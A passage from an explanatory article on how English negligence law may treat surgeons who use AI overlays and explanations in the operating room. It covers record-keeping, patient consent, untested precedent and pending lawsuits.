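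Keeping logs for six months may not be enough, because a patient in England usually has three years to bring a claim, counted from the injury or from the day the patient learned of it. Hospitals would be wise to save the video with the overlay, the software version, and a note of what the surgeon concluded before switching the overlay on. Unlike an explanation, this record would show whether the surgeon made a mistake by following the AI or had already made it alone.

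Hashimoto and colleagues advise surgeons seeking consent to tell patients what the AI will do during the operation and how the surgeon can override it. Berz thinks English law may require a specific warning if doctors know that the system performs worse in a group the patient belongs to. The duty is less certain if nobody has tested the system in that group, which gives hospitals an incentive not to test unless regulators require it.

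### Where the law is untested

Hashimoto and colleagues say there is little formal precedent on surgical AI. Berz's framework is a proposal for how English courts should reason, and it excludes generative AI and robotic tools that need a surgeon's supervision, so it may not apply to written rationales from a language model. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, argue that several medical negligence precedents stop working properly once a system's recommendation has the same standing as a human instruction. This is one reason they rank interpretability alongside empirical testing.

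No known ruling decides whether a surgeon may rely on an AI explanation that later proves unfaithful, or whether switching off an available explanation is careless. It is also unclear how a court would treat a surgeon who had only seconds to read a warning. The TruDi lawsuits in Texas could produce an early ruling on AI in the operating room, but a court could decide them without considering what the system should have explained.
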